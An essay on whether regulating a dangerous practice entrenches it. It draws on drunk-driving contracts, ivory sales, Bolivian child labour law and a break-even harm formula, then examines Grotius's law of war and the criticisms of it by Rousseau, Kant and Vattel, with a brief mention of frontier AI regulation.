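# Does Regulating a Dangerous Practice Entrench It? From Grotius on War to Frontier AI

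## What the problem is and how it could be tested

The legitimation problem is the worry that regulating how people carry out a dangerous practice makes the practice more accepted and harder to end. It arises wherever a government writes rules for something that many people want to abolish, such as war, slave trading, execution, nuclear weapons and, more recently, the development of very capable artificial intelligence. People who want to end a practice, not just regulate it, are abolitionists in the general sense. They fear entrenchment, meaning that regulation makes the practice harder to abolish than it would otherwise have been. Defenders of the rules reply that the practice hurts people today, that abolition may be decades away or may never come, and that a regulated practice is sometimes easier to end than an unregulated one.

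Students Against Driving Drunk (SADD), an American school programme founded in 1981, had the same problem. It asked teenagers and their parents to sign a "Contract for Life". The teenager promised to call home, at any hour, if he was drunk or with a drunk driver, and the parent promised to fetch him with no questions asked that night. The contract did not give teenagers permission to drink. *Student Anti-Drinking Groups Gain Adherents, But Advocates of 'No Use' Remain Skeptical* (Flax, 1991) reports that US Education Department officials nevertheless wrote to SADD in 1989 that, although it did not expressly condone drinking, the contract's implicit message was "mixed". SADD had already dropped wording that implied the signer himself had been drinking, and it later added a note in bold type requiring all young people to adopt a "no-use policy".

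SADD's leaders pointed out that 6,280 Americans aged 15 to 19 died in alcohol-related traffic accidents in 1981, and nearly 2,700 in 1990. But those figures cover the whole country, including schools without a SADD chapter, so they can't separate the contract's effect from that of everything else that changed in the decade. CRAFFT, a screening programme for teenage substance use, cites research by John Knight and Sion Kim Harris that did have a comparison group. Teenagers who received the contract at their pediatrician's office were significantly less likely to ride with a driver who had been using alcohol or drugs. This suggests that the contract makes a night out less dangerous, but it doesn't address the critics' concern about how many teenagers would drink.

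### Forbidding, ignoring and setting conditions

A legislature can forbid a dangerous activity, leave it alone, or set conduct rules for it, which govern how people do it but not whether they may. Lawyers separate these two questions most sharply in the law of war. *Jus ad bellum* is the law on whether a state may go to war, and *jus in bello*, also called humanitarian law, is the law on how both sides may fight, regardless of who is in the right. For example, soldiers on both sides are forbidden to shoot prisoners, but an invading army's obedience to that rule does not make its invasion lawful.

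The word "permitted" also covers two different cases. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright calls a permission weak when the act is merely not forbidden, and strong, roughly, when the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. He drew the distinction because nobody can list all possible acts in advance. People keep inventing new ones, and a new activity has only weak permission at first because no lawgiver has thought about it yet.

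Strong permissions also come in degrees. The weakest is toleration, in which the authority undertakes not to interfere but offers no protection against anyone else. If the authority also forbids others to get in the way, the holder has what von Wright calls a right, and if it orders others to make the act possible, the holder has a claim. The words "you may" alone don't specify which of these is meant, and *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety*, published in the philosophy journal *Theoria* in 2024, still addresses the difficulty. The step from toleration to protection is the important one for the legitimation problem, so from here on "strong permission" means that the law positively allows an act and protects those who do it from liability or interference. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius described a permission of this kind for soldiers in publicly declared wars.

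A rule of the form "if you do X, do it this way" does not logically permit X. Von Wright's example is an order to shut a certain window if it starts raining, which nobody reads as permitting rain. Another example, known as gentle murder, comes from a paradox of Forrester's. Robinson (2010), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, restates its two rules: Smith must not murder Jones, and if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently. An ordinary reader sees no conflict between these rules, and the second does not weaken the first.

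Forrester argued that a standard formal logic of obligation produces a contradiction here. Suppose Smith does murder Jones. By the conditional rule, he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and in this logic whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the ban. The problem comes from inferring "do it" from "do it gently". Abolitionists fear that the public will make a similar inference, from "do it gently" to "you may do it".

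The public can sometimes reasonably infer permission from regulation. Most regulated practices, unlike murder, have no ban alongside the rules on how to conduct them. If a legislature sets detailed rules for an activity without addressing whether anyone should do it, a reader can fairly infer that it considered the activity and allowed it. This is roughly von Wright's test for strong permission. He adds that a permission can follow from an authority's other norms without the authority noticing. For example, a statute that requires officials to certify every operator who meets the standard permits the activity, regardless of its preamble. Drafters can try to prevent the inference by stating that nothing in the act authorises the practice. SADD's bold note was such a disclaimer, but some educators remained sceptical.

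This argument mixes two meanings of "legitimacy". A practice has normative legitimacy if it is justified, and empirical legitimacy if people believe it is, rightly or wrongly. Kieran Tinkler, a legal officer in the Royal Air Force, uses this distinction in the Lieber Institute's *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (2023) to argue that the law of war affects empirical legitimacy but cannot by itself supply normative legitimacy. The legitimation problem is mostly a claim about belief. A rule about slave ships may have made some people more comfortable with the slave trade, though nobody thinks it made the trade just.

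The most recent case needs three more terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the main policy dispute about frontier AI as whether to regulate the models themselves or how people use them. Training is the computation that produces a model. Developers can change a model's behaviour at this stage, for instance by adjusting the training data, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, points out that their customers cannot. Deployment is putting the model to use, inside or outside the developer's company, so a company can deploy a model that the public has never seen.

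### How rules might entrench a practice

Regulation can entrench a practice most directly by giving firms legal protection. A firm that has followed the rules may have a defence when someone sues it, and a claim to compensation if a later government shuts it down. Von Wright considers the idea that to tolerate an act is to promise not to interfere with it. If people understand permission in roughly this way, a later ban will look like a broken promise, and the firm's owners will argue that it is one.

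Regulation could also entrench a practice by making people think it is safer. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter of an American report on tobacco, describes how this could happen with a risky habit. If people think the habit has become safer, more of them may start, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may go back. The chapter gives light and filter cigarettes as a bad example. They led more people to smoke, and smokers smoked more cigarettes a day on average.

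Reassurance may also work by removing shame. Hsiang and Sekar's 2016 working paper, *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, found that a one-time legal sale of ivory in 2008 increased poaching, although economists had some reason to hope that legal tusks would displace poached ones. *Did a Legal Ivory Sale Increase Smuggling and Poaching?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports their estimate that illegal ivory production grew by 66 per cent after the sale. They found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths, the poaching of other species or Chinese purchases of other precious materials. According to Save the Elephants' *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching study shows*, they think the sale reduced the stigma of ivory and gave smugglers cover. The rise in poaching is an estimate from one event, and the stigma explanation is a guess,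 since dead elephants and seized tusks don't measure attitudes.

Regulation also gives companies and regulators something to lose if the practice is abolished. Companies spend money on compliance and would like to earn it back. Rules that are expensive to follow keep small competitors out, so the remaining companies may come to like the rules. The regulator has staff, a budget and expertise devoted to the practice. All of this can happen even if the public thinks no better of the practice than before.

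Reformers have limited time and money, and a campaign for better conditions can use up both. The worst abuses also attract the most supporters to a cause, so a rule that ends them can leave abolitionists with a less stirring case against what remains. A campaigner who helped write the rules may find it awkward to denounce the result.

### How rules might weaken it

Rules cost money to follow, and some people will give up the practice rather than pay. They may give it up just to avoid an inspector, as apparently happened in Bolivia after it legalised work by children as young as ten in 2014. Children of ten and eleven could work for themselves, and those of twelve and thirteen could work for others with permission from their parents and a local office. All of them gained the protections of adult workers, including the minimum wage. The law gave strong permission with conduct rules attached,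 so anyone worried about legitimation would have predicted more child labour.

Child labour fell while the law was in force. Lakdawala, Martínez and Vera-Cossio (2025), in *Reducing child labour*, compared children just under fourteen, whom the law affected, with children just over fourteen, whom it did not, before the law, during it, and after the government reversed its main provisions in 2018. Under the law, the younger group became nearly 4 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of about 22 per cent. The drop was largest near the labour ministry's offices and in visible workplaces such as shops, and it faded after the reversal. Inspections had more than doubled, and informal employers seem to have stopped hiring young children to avoid them. But the law did badly at its stated aim of protecting working children, as the economists found no improvement in safety or injuries among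 those who kept working.

Rules can also weaken a practice more slowly, by producing evidence against it. When operators must report deaths and accidents, abolitionists can cite records where they previously had rumours. A legislature that requires safety precautions also concedes that the practice is dangerous, and opponents can quote that concession for years.

The strongest regulatory tool is prior approval by an authority able to refuse. Prior approval forbids an activity until the authority has allowed the particular instance, usually by granting a licence. If the government does nothing, the next instance cannot go ahead, whereas without prior approval the practice would continue. But an authority that rarely refuses mostly hands out strong permissions, and it employs officials who have a stake in the practice. The same office can therefore restrain a practice or entrench it, and its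 refusal rate is a better guide than its founding statute to which it does.

### A break-even calculation

How much entrenchment would it take to make good rules a bad bargain? The usual formula comes from drug policy. Marlatt (2013), in *Harm Reduction Come As You Are*, quotes a public health working group which treats total harm as total use multiplied by the average harm per unit of use. The Institute of Medicine splits use further, into the number of users and how much each one uses, but the simple version will do:

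total harm = amount of the practice × harm per instance

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that rules cut the harm per instance by 40 per cent. Each instance then does 0.6 of its former harm, so the rules increase total harm only if they raise the number of instances by more than about 67 per cent (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). In general, if the rules cut harm per instance by a fraction *c*, the break-even increase is *c*/(1 − *c*).

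The amount here is a total over time, because entrenchment is mainly about how long a practice lasts. The last column below is for a practice that would end in ten years without rules but continues at a steady yearly level with them.

| Cut in harm per instance | Break-even rise in amount | Break-even lifetime, if 10 years without rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11.1 years |
| 40% | 67% | 16.7 years |
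| 80% | 400% | 50 years |

Cosmetic rules can easily do more harm than good, since delaying abolition by little more than a year wipes out the benefit of a 10 per cent cut in harm. Rules that remove most of the harm would have to delay abolition for much longer to do the same. If abolition was never going to happen, rules could do net harm only by increasing how much of the practice takes place each year.

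The ivory sale's figure is just under 67 per cent only by coincidence. The sale did not make each act of poaching less harmful, so its break-even rise was zero.

The formula can show an improvement on average even when some people do worse. The Institute of Medicine cites a study in which air bags cut road deaths overall by between 13.8 and 26.1 per cent while deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the cars went up. Nobody can observe a 40 per cent cut in harm when the harm lies in a rare catastrophe, as with nuclear weapons. Some abolitionists would reject the calculation itself, because they hold that a less painful enslavement is still enslavement.

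### What would count as evidence

A direct test of the "wrong message" theory would check whether official approval goes along with more of the behaviour. The Institute of Medicine comes close to this with a table of eight measures, showing whether each carries symbolic approval and how it affects the undesired behaviour. Approval and increases in the behaviour hardly match. Light cigarettes carried no government approval, yet consumption rose. Mandatory seat belts do not endorse fast driving, yet drivers speed somewhat more (though fewer people die on balance). Needle exchanges do carry symbolic approval of injecting, but the table records no increase in drug use. This suggests that people respond more to feeling safe than to what the state seems to endorse. However, the table covers only eight measures, the report calls some of the entries conjectural, and the research stops in 2001.

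It also deals with individual habits. The larger historical claim is about whether a society abolishes a practice, and the evidence on that is much thinner. Tinkler notes that few data exist on whether compliance with humanitarian law affects people's views of violence in war. The charge that humanitarian law legitimises war is still current, as in the title argument of Piperides (2025), *How International Legal Humanitarianism Legitimises War*. A survey experiment could fill part of the gap by telling half the respondents that an attack had followed the rules and comparing their approval with that of the other half. But that would measure empirical legitimacy, and a practice can gain approval without lasting any longer.

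To show that regulation entrenched a practice, one needs to know how long the practice would have lasted without the rules. The ideal test would compare two similar countries that share a practice, only one of which regulates it, and see which abolishes it first. Such a comparison is seldom available, and for war or nuclear weapons there is only one world to study. Even the Bolivian study, which had a proper comparison group and a reversal, measured how many children worked in a given year, so it couldn't show whether the law had brought a lasting end to child labour nearer. An effect large enough to matter could also be too small to detect. If a practice has a 10 per cent chance of abolition each year, it will last ten years on average. Rules that lower the chance to 6 per cent extend this to almost seventeen years, enough to cancel a 40 per cent cut in yearly harm, and no historian could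 tell those two chances apart from one country's record.

Selection makes the effect of regulation even harder to measure. The Institute of Medicine explains that nobody can easily tell whether methadone prolongs addiction, because the addicts who take it are the ones who failed to quit heroin without it. Similarly, governments tend to regulate what they cannot abolish, so regulated practices would look long-lived even if regulation had no effect. The opposite error is as easy to make. Growing public disgust can lead first to a regulation and then to a ban, and the regulation will look like a step towards the ban even though disgust alone caused both.

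The historical record can supply traces of the mechanisms. If regulation entrenched the practice, we should find opponents of abolition citing the rules as a reason to go no further, owners claiming protection under them, and abolitionists complaining that their allies had stopped campaigning. If the rules helped bring about abolition, we should find abolitionists using the inspectors' figures and the licensing authority refusing licences.

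## What Grotius permitted in war and what he took back

Hugo Grotius began writing about the law of war for a company that wanted to keep a captured ship. On 25 February 1603 the Dutch captain Jacob van Heemskerck attacked the *Santa Catarina*, a Portuguese merchant ship, in the Strait of Singapore, and her crew surrendered by nightfall. The auction of ship and cargo in Amsterdam the next year raised more than three million guilders, about £300,000 at the time. Martine van Ittersum explains in her introduction to Grotius's *Commentary on the Law of Prize and Booty* (2006) that the capture was legally awkward because van Heemskerck had no commission to attack Portuguese shipping. His employers had sent him to trade and had forbidden him to use force except in self-defence or to recover losses.

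An Amsterdam court awarded the prize jointly to van Heemskerck, his crew and the Dutch East India Company, into which his employers had merged. The company still wanted to win over the Dutch public and foreign kings. In September 1604 a friend whose brother sat on the company's board asked Grotius, then a little-known lawyer of 21, to write a defence. The directors hoped for a short, angry pamphlet about Portuguese crimes. Grotius spent two years writing a theory of the law of war that filled 163 folios. By then the Dutch were about to negotiate with Spain, and he published only one chapter, on the freedom of the seas, in 1609. The rest stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century.

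The brief relies heavily on the lack of a judge. Grotius argued that the Portuguese had harassed Dutch merchants and the Asian peoples who traded with them, and that no effective court could hold them to account at sea. He reasoned that people without a judge may enforce their own rights, so even a trading company could fight a just war and keep what it captured as compensation. He also argued that van Heemskerck had acted for a sovereign Dutch state in its public war against the king of Spain and Portugal. Few contemporaries would have accepted this, because the Dutch were in revolt against that king. Even their ally Henry IV of France declared in 1609 that they might be free but were certainly not sovereign. Both arguments also required the Dutch to be in the right, but twenty years later Grotius described a rule that let a captor keep his prize whether or not his cause was just.

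Grotius was in exile in Paris when he finished *The Law of War and Peace*, which he published in 1625, early in the Thirty Years' War. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hugo Grotius*, he had backed the losing side in a Dutch religious and political struggle, received a life sentence in 1619, and escaped from prison two years later in a book chest. In the preface, known as the Prolegomena, he explained that he wrote the book because he saw Christians going to war for slight reasons or none, and then fighting with a lack of restraint that would have shamed barbarians.

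### Which wars are just

Grotius opens Book I with people who, like independent states, share no civil law that could settle their disputes (I.1.1). In chapter 2 he argues that war can be lawful. Natural law, by which he means the rules that reason can work out from human nature, forbids only force that violates other people's rights, and a man who defends his life or property does not violate anyone's rights. Grotius also argues at length against Christian pacifists that the Gospel does not forbid every war.

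In the first chapter of Book II, Grotius gives three just causes for war: defence, the recovery of property or debts, and punishment. He does not accept a neighbour's growing power as a just cause, however frightening. Later chapters of Book II deal with unjust causes, doubtful causes and the dangers of going to war rashly even on good grounds.

Grotius allows a ruler with a just cause to do what is necessary to secure his right (III.1.2). The ruler may, for example, bombard a ship full of pirates even if a few women and children are on board (III.1.4). Even then, he must expect the good to be much greater than the harm, or at least much more likely, and if he is in doubt he should favour other people's interests over his own. A ruler without a just cause has no such rights under natural law. Under these rules alone, an aggressor's soldiers would be murderers and robbers.

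### What a declaration of war changes

Grotius thought war was also governed by a second body of law, the law of nations. In his sense, this law gets its authority from the consent of all nations, or at least many of them, and is proved by long practice (Grotius, *On the Law of War and Peace*, I.1.14). Under it, a solemn war has special legal effects whichever side is in the right. Francis Kelsey, in his translation *De Jure Belli ac Pacis Libri Tres* (1925), often calls such a war "lawful", which can mislead because the word refers to the war's form, not its cause (III.3.1).

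For a war to be solemn, sovereign powers must be fighting on both sides, and one of them must have publicly declared war on the other (III.3.5). Pirates can't meet the first requirement, even if they treat one another fairly, while a state that behaves unjustly is still a state (III.3.2). The second is easy to meet, since a ruler may attack as soon as he has declared war (III.3.13) and the declaration could be a formality. Before fighting King Pyrrhus, the Romans had one of his soldiers buy some ground in Rome, and they declared war on him there (III.3.7). According to Grotius, nations required a declaration to make it certain that the war was between two peoples or their heads, not private persons acting on their own (III.3.11).

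In return for these formalities, both sides receive three legal benefits.

Soldiers get impunity for killing. A soldier caught in another country can't be punished there as a murderer or a thief, and no other ruler may make war on him for what he did (III.4.3). The impunity covers the killing of anyone in enemy territory (III.4.6), including women and infants (III.4.9), of prisoners at any time after their capture (III.4.10), and of people who have surrendered unconditionally (III.4.12). Soldiers may also destroy and plunder enemy property (III.5.1).

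Captors own what they take, "without limit or restriction", and all nations must protect them and anyone who buys from them (III.6.2). Captors may also enslave their prisoners, including those who have done nothing wrong and those who merely happened to be in the enemy's country when war broke out (III.7.1). The children of enslaved women are slaves too, generation after generation (III.7.2).

These permissions are all strong, but to different degrees. Grotius describes permission as the silence of the law, but adds that it forbids anyone to obstruct what the law permits (I.1.9). Impunity for killing shields a soldier from foreign courts, but the enemy may still shoot back. Ownership goes further, because other nations must respect it. The slave owner has the strongest position. Courts will support him, so Grotius denies the slave any right to resist by force (III.7.7).

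The law of nations also bans some acts. If natural law permits killing a man, it does not matter whether he is killed with a sword or with poison, but the law of nations forbids poison (III.4.15). Grotius suspects that kings started this rule, since their guards protect them better against weapons than against poison. The law of nations also forbids poisoning weapons and wells (III.4.16) and hiring treacherous assassins (III.4.18). The better nations forbid rape, but not all nations do (III.4.19).

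Grotius may have been reporting these practices without approving of them. Most of his evidence is ancient, and much of it is literary. For the killing of infants he cites a psalm, Homer, and the Thracians' slaughter of women and children at Mycalessus. He remarks that the Roman commanders Titus and Germanicus, who did such things, were not thought cruel, because this sort of cruelty had become so customary. He sounds like a historian who dislikes what he has found. But the law of nations comes from custom, so a jurist who records a custom as law, unlike a writer who reports that people steal, helps to keep it in force.

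### Why the side in the wrong gets the same protection

Grotius gives two reasons for treating both sides alike, and both follow from the absence of a common judge (III.4.4). The first is that deciding whose cause was just would draw other nations into the war. He cites the people of Massilia, now Marseille, who declined to judge between Caesar and Pompey because the question was beyond their competence and power.

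Suppose that a captain in a position like van Heemskerck's brings a captured ship into a neutral port and offers the cargo for sale. If his title depended on the justice of the war, the port's judges would have to rule on the war before anyone could safely buy the cargo, and whichever side lost would treat the ruling as a hostile act. Under Grotius's rule, the judges need only ask whether the war was solemn and whether the captor had secured the ship, which by then-recent European custom meant holding it for 24 hours (III.6.3). They can answer both questions without deciding which side's cause was just.

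His other reason is that, even when a war is plainly defensive, outsiders can hardly tell when defence, recovery or punishment has gone too far. So nations preferred to leave that judgment to the consciences of those fighting.

The argument about outsiders is good as far as it goes, since a war that draws in ten countries is worse than a war between two. But a rule that gives a conqueror secure title also makes conquest more profitable, because people will pay more for goods that nobody can reclaim. The rule may therefore keep wars small and still encourage rulers to start them. In the break-even calculation, these effects change the amount of war in opposite directions, and Grotius discusses only the favourable one. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro treat this protection of conquest as central to the legal order that states renounced in 1928.

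Under this rule, outsiders still have to make the dangerous judgement of who counts as a sovereign, because a king's war against his own subjects does not have these effects (III.3.11). The king of Spain regarded the Dutch as his own subjects in revolt. A neutral judge who recognised the sale of the *Santa Catarina* on the ground that the ship was an ordinary capture in a solemn war would have been siding with the Dutch on the question they were fighting over.

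### Slavery as the lesser evil

Grotius gives a different reason for slavery, one close to what we would now call harm reduction. Captors could kill their prisoners with impunity, and the right to own and sell them gave captors a motive to keep them alive (III.7.5). Nations extended this right to the prisoners' children, arguing that the children would never have been born if the captors had used their full right to kill.

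He supports this with the example of civil wars, where the victors could not enslave their prisoners and often killed them. Comparing civil wars with foreign wars is the right kind of comparison, since only captors in foreign wars could profit from their prisoners. But it is weak evidence, because the two kinds of war differ in many other ways and he relies on a few passages in Plutarch and Tacitus.

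Grotius limits the permission to its purpose. Some theologians held that a prisoner taken in an unjust war sinned if he ran away from his master. Grotius disagrees. The nations wanted to give captors a reason to spare lives, and the legal power to hold and reclaim a slave was enough for that, so they had no need to bind the slave's conscience as well. He concludes that when a law exists only to avoid a greater evil, we should not rashly interpret it as making criminal what people could otherwise do (III.7.6). The slave may therefore escape and even take with him fair payment for his work, but he may not fight his master.

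By 1625 Christians no longer enslaved one another in war. They held prisoners for ransom instead, and Grotius reports that Muslims did the same among themselves (III.7.9). He credits Christianity with the change and calls it a small degree of progress. So the legal permission to enslave prisoners had not stopped Christians from giving up the practice among themselves. Ransom may have made this easier, since it gave captors another way to profit from a living prisoner. But the custom protected only fellow believers, and Grotius still set out the old rule in full.

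### Permitted, but not right

Before listing these effects, Grotius warns that people use "permitted" in two senses (III.4.2). Sometimes they mean that an act is right, or at least free from blame, even if something nobler was possible. His example is marrying a second time. At other times they mean only that nobody will punish the act. Fornication was permitted in this sense among many peoples, and so was theft among the Spartans. Killing in a solemn war is permitted in this second sense.

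Six chapters later he returns to the warning and says that he must retrace his steps and take away from those who wage war "nearly all the privileges which I seemed to grant, yet did not grant" (III.10.1). If the cause of a war is unjust, then everything done in it is morally unjust, even if the ruler declared the war properly (III.10.3). Kelsey has "unjust from the point of view of moral injustice", a literal rendering of Grotius's *interna iniustitia*, or internal injustice. The English edition based on Jean Barbeyrac's, *The Rights of War and Peace* (2005), has "unjust in themselves". This older wording is blunter and makes the withdrawal harder to read as a matter of private scruple.

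The withdrawal has practical consequences for people who knowingly take part in an unjust war. Grotius says they cannot reach heaven without repenting, and that repenting requires them to make good the harm they did if they have the time and the means. He then sets out who owes what (III.10.4). Those who caused the war, by their power or their advice, are liable for everything that ordinarily follows from war. They are also liable for unusual harms if they ordered them, or could have prevented them and didn't. Generals are liable for what happened under their command. Soldiers who acted together, for instance in burning a city, are each liable for the total damage.

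Grotius rejects some writers' argument that captors owe nothing back because people who go to war tacitly agree to let the winner keep what he takes. He says that nobody should be presumed to gamble with his property like that, and that war is nothing like a contract (III.10.5). Legal ownership gave outsiders a clear rule so that they could stay out of the war, but a legal owner can still have a moral duty to give the thing back. Grotius therefore keeps the argument from the lack of a common judge while denying that it justifies the captor.

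### A captured city

Suppose a king wants his neighbour's harbour but has no just claim to it. He declares war in the morning and attacks in the afternoon. His army storms the harbour city, kills soldiers and townspeople, burns a district and carries off the silver. The soldiers also enslave a resident, as the old law of nations allowed. A foreign merchant later buys some of the silver in good faith.

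| Event | Legal effect | Duty in conscience |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers kill people in the city | No other country may punish them (III.4.3) | The killing was wrong, and those responsible must make good the loss (III.10.3–4) |
| Soldiers burn a district | They have impunity (III.5.1) | Each soldier who took part is responsible for the total damage (III.10.4) |
| The army takes the silver | Ownership passes, and other nations must protect it (III.6.2) | The takers must restore it (III.10.3–5) |
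| A merchant buys some of the silver | He becomes its owner (III.6.2) | He must return it, but may deduct some of his costs (III.10.6) |
| Soldiers enslave a resident | Courts support the master (III.7.1, III.7.7) | The resident may escape (III.7.6), and the captor owes him restitution (III.10.3) |

Grotius says that even the merchant, who harmed nobody, must return the silver, because its original owner neither agreed to lose it nor deserved to. The merchant may deduct what he spent on it, but no more than getting it back was worth to an owner who had given it up for lost. If he has already used or sold the silver without fault, he owes only what he gained from it.

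Grotius gives the example of Camerina, whose people the Roman commander Publius Claudius captured and sold at auction. The Romans came to doubt that he had acted in good faith. Although the sale had enriched their treasury, they searched for the captives, bought them back, gave them somewhere to live on the Aventine hill and restored their estates (III.10.6).

Nobody forced the Romans to do this, and nobody could have forced the king in the example. The townspeople can't sue him, foreign courts will uphold his title, and his neighbours may not attack him for what his army did. Only his own conscience can enforce the duties in the right-hand column. That was a more serious sanction in 1625 than it may sound, because a believing king with a confessor had reason to fear dying with stolen silver in his treasury. But he has a duty to restore what he took only if his war was unjust, and a king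 who has started a war has usually persuaded himself that it is just.

Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden, one of the chief commanders of the Thirty Years' War, greatly admired Grotius's book, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. We can't tell from this whether he preferred the permissions or the restraints, but he evidently found nothing in it that obliged him to stop fighting. Rousseau and Kant later accused Grotius of supplying excuses for rulers, while the Swiss jurist Vattel kept Grotius's distinction between legal effect and conscience.

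### Restraint for the side in the right

The rest of what Grotius takes back applies to rulers who do have a just cause. Chapters 11 to 16 of Book III deal with killing, devastation, captured property, prisoners, rule over the conquered, and goods the enemy had earlier taken from others. A just cause does not justify everything done for it. In conscience, nobody may intentionally kill another person except as a just punishment or when there is no other way to protect life and property (III.11.2). If the king in the example had been recovering a harbour that was really his, his soldiers would still have done wrong by massacring the townspeople.

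Grotius also limits who on the enemy side deserves punishment. He excludes people who were forced to fight, such as the Athenians, whom King Mithridates compelled to resist Rome (III.11.3). He also takes from Aristotle a category of fault between bad luck and deliberate wrong. For example, a man who throws a javelin on a public road and hits someone didn't mean to, but he could have foreseen it. He must pay for the harm but often deserves no further punishment, least of all death (III.11.4). Grotius separates those who started a war from those who followed them, and notes that the Athenians repented of their decree to put the whole city of Mytilene to death rather than just the leaders of its revolt (III.11.5). Even among leaders, he distinguishes those who fought for a cause that could mislead a decent person, such as loyalty to an ally (III.11.6).

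He also urges armies to spare children, and normally women and old men, along with priests, farmers, merchants and prisoners. He tolerates devastating land only when it will quickly make the enemy ask for peace. A victor should take no more property than he is owed, and should leave a conquered people some of their own government if he safely can. Much of this resembles later humanitarian law, but Grotius addressed these limits to the conscience of the ruler or commander, whereas a soldier could plead the impunity they qualify in a foreign court.

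An edition could also print what Grotius permitted without everything he took back. A. C. Campbell's abridged English translation, which an American publisher included in the *Universal Classics Library* (1901), has the chapters on killing, plunder, conquest and prisoners, and most of those on moderation, but omits chapter 10.

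## Rousseau, Kant and later readers on whether Grotius excused war

Jean-Jacques Rousseau remembered his father, a Geneva watchmaker, at his bench with the works of Tacitus, Plutarch and Grotius among his tools. Tuck (2005) retells the scene in *Grotius and the Laws of War II*, his introduction to a modern edition, to show how much authority Grotius's book had gained in its first century. Rousseau came to think that Grotius was a child in political theory, and a dishonest one. He accused Grotius of turning the habits of the strong into rights. A generation later, Immanuel Kant complained that rulers cited Grotius to justify their wars, although his rules had no power to stop them.

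### Rousseau on right and fact

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau complains that Grotius constantly tries to "establish right by fact", and that no method could suit tyrants better (I.2). The complaint is about government, not war. Grotius had denied that all power exists for the benefit of the governed, and given slavery as an example. Rousseau replies that the existence of slaves shows only that somebody once enslaved them by force.

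The objection applies even better to the law of war, because Grotius treated long practice as proof of the law of nations. By that standard, if enough nations kill their prisoners and nobody punishes them, the killing becomes legally permitted. Rousseau thought a "right" of this kind adds nothing to the force behind it (I.3). In his example, a man held up by an armed robber has to hand over his purse, but he has no duty to do so if he can keep it.

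Rousseau then rejects Grotius's excuse for enslaving prisoners, that it is an alternative to killing them (I.4). He denies that captors have any right to kill. He says war is a relation between states, and individuals are enemies only as soldiers. A soldier who surrenders becomes an ordinary man again, and nobody may take his life. The captor therefore cannot offer to spare the prisoner's life in exchange for his freedom, and by enslaving him instead of killing him for nothing, he "has killed him usefully". Even if the captor could make that offer, the prisoner would owe him no obedience, because the two would still be at war.

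This is a good objection to a certain kind of harm reduction. Slavery looked merciful to Grotius because he compared it with massacre, which he assumed the law would not punish. If the law had protected prisoners' lives, slavery would have had no such excuse. In the break-even calculation, the benefit of a rule depends on how much harm people would do without it, so a jurist who assumes that harm would be extreme can make almost any rule look humane.

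Rousseau is less fair to Grotius's text. In his chapter on slavery, he does not mention that Grotius distinguished impunity from a true right, or that Grotius also allowed the slave to run away. He even argues from fact, claiming that his own view of war agrees with the constant practice of all civilised peoples, though he adds that his principles rest on reason, while Grotius's rest on the authority of poets.

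In *Fragments of an Essay on The State of War*, which he wrote in the mid-1750s, Rousseau says the jurists' "seductive doctrines" led him to admire the peace and justice of the civil order. Then he closed the book, left the lecture room and saw starving people and a handful of oppressors. His complaint is about empirical legitimacy, since the books made a violent order look respectable. But he describes this effect only on himself, and it ended when he went outside.

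### Kant's sorry comforters

Kant attacks Grotius, Vattel and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), in the article that proposes a federation of free states. He calls them "sorry comforters" in the translation Tuck quotes, and "irritating comforters" in a less well-known one. The German phrase comes from Luther's Bible, where Job uses it for the friends whose consolation makes his suffering worse.

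Kant argues that a code can't have legal force among states with no common power above them. He knows of no case in which a state gave up its plans because somebody quoted writers like Grotius, yet people still quote them to justify war. A peace treaty ends one war but leaves each state the judge of its own case, free to find a new pretext. Kant concludes that a law of nations containing a right to make war means nothing, since each side would use force to settle what is right. He wanted a league of peace that would begin with one powerful republic and gradually take in other states.

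Kant's two charges can both be true, even though codes that have no influence on states seem unable to encourage war. It takes much less to excuse a ruler than to restrain him. Restraining a king who wants his neighbour's harbour requires somebody able to stop him, while a book can excuse him just by persuading people who would like to be persuaded, such as his allies, his bankers and perhaps the king himself.

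The permissions in Grotius's law were also easier to enforce than the limits, because foreign courts could uphold them, while the limits depended on the ruler's conscience. So Kant was roughly right about the limits but went too far in denying that any of the code had legal force. The charge that Grotius licensed war is more serious because the enforceable rules were the ones that helped the winner.

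It is much harder to show that the excuse caused any wars. Kant doesn't name a ruler who would have kept the peace without Grotius to quote. The Dutch East India Company captured its ship before it had Grotius's theory, and a king who decides on war before looking for authorities would probably have fought without them. Kant's claim that legal argument never stopped a war is also hard to prove, because a king who quietly dropped his plans after reading a book would leave historians very little evidence.

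Kant himself was encouraged that states still appeal to law when they want war. He took this as evidence of a moral disposition that might one day prevail. A king who claims a just cause at least admits that he needs one, and his critics can dispute whether he has it.

### Vattel's regular war

Emer de Vattel, the Swiss jurist on Kant's list, published *The Law of Nations* in 1758. Its third book, *Of War*, is at first as severe about unjust war as anything in Grotius. A sovereign who fights without a lawful cause has no rights at all and is guilty of every death and burnt house (§§183–184). He must send prisoners home at his own expense and compensate the families he has ruined. Vattel then points out that the sovereign's private fortune would not cover this, and that he has no right to give away his subjects' property or the nation's land (§186). Vattel hoped that rulers who thought about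 this would be slower to start wars.

But Vattel also reduced the number of people who were guilty. Grotius had made generals and soldiers liable for the harm they did in an unjust war. Vattel was surprised that "the judicious Grotius" could think so, because no government could function if its soldiers judged the justice of every order (§187). Subjects should presume that their sovereign is right unless the war is indisputably unjust, which Vattel thought hardly ever happens. They must return their loot if the injustice comes to light, but only the sovereign has to pay for the damage, which Vattel had just explained the sovereign can't do.

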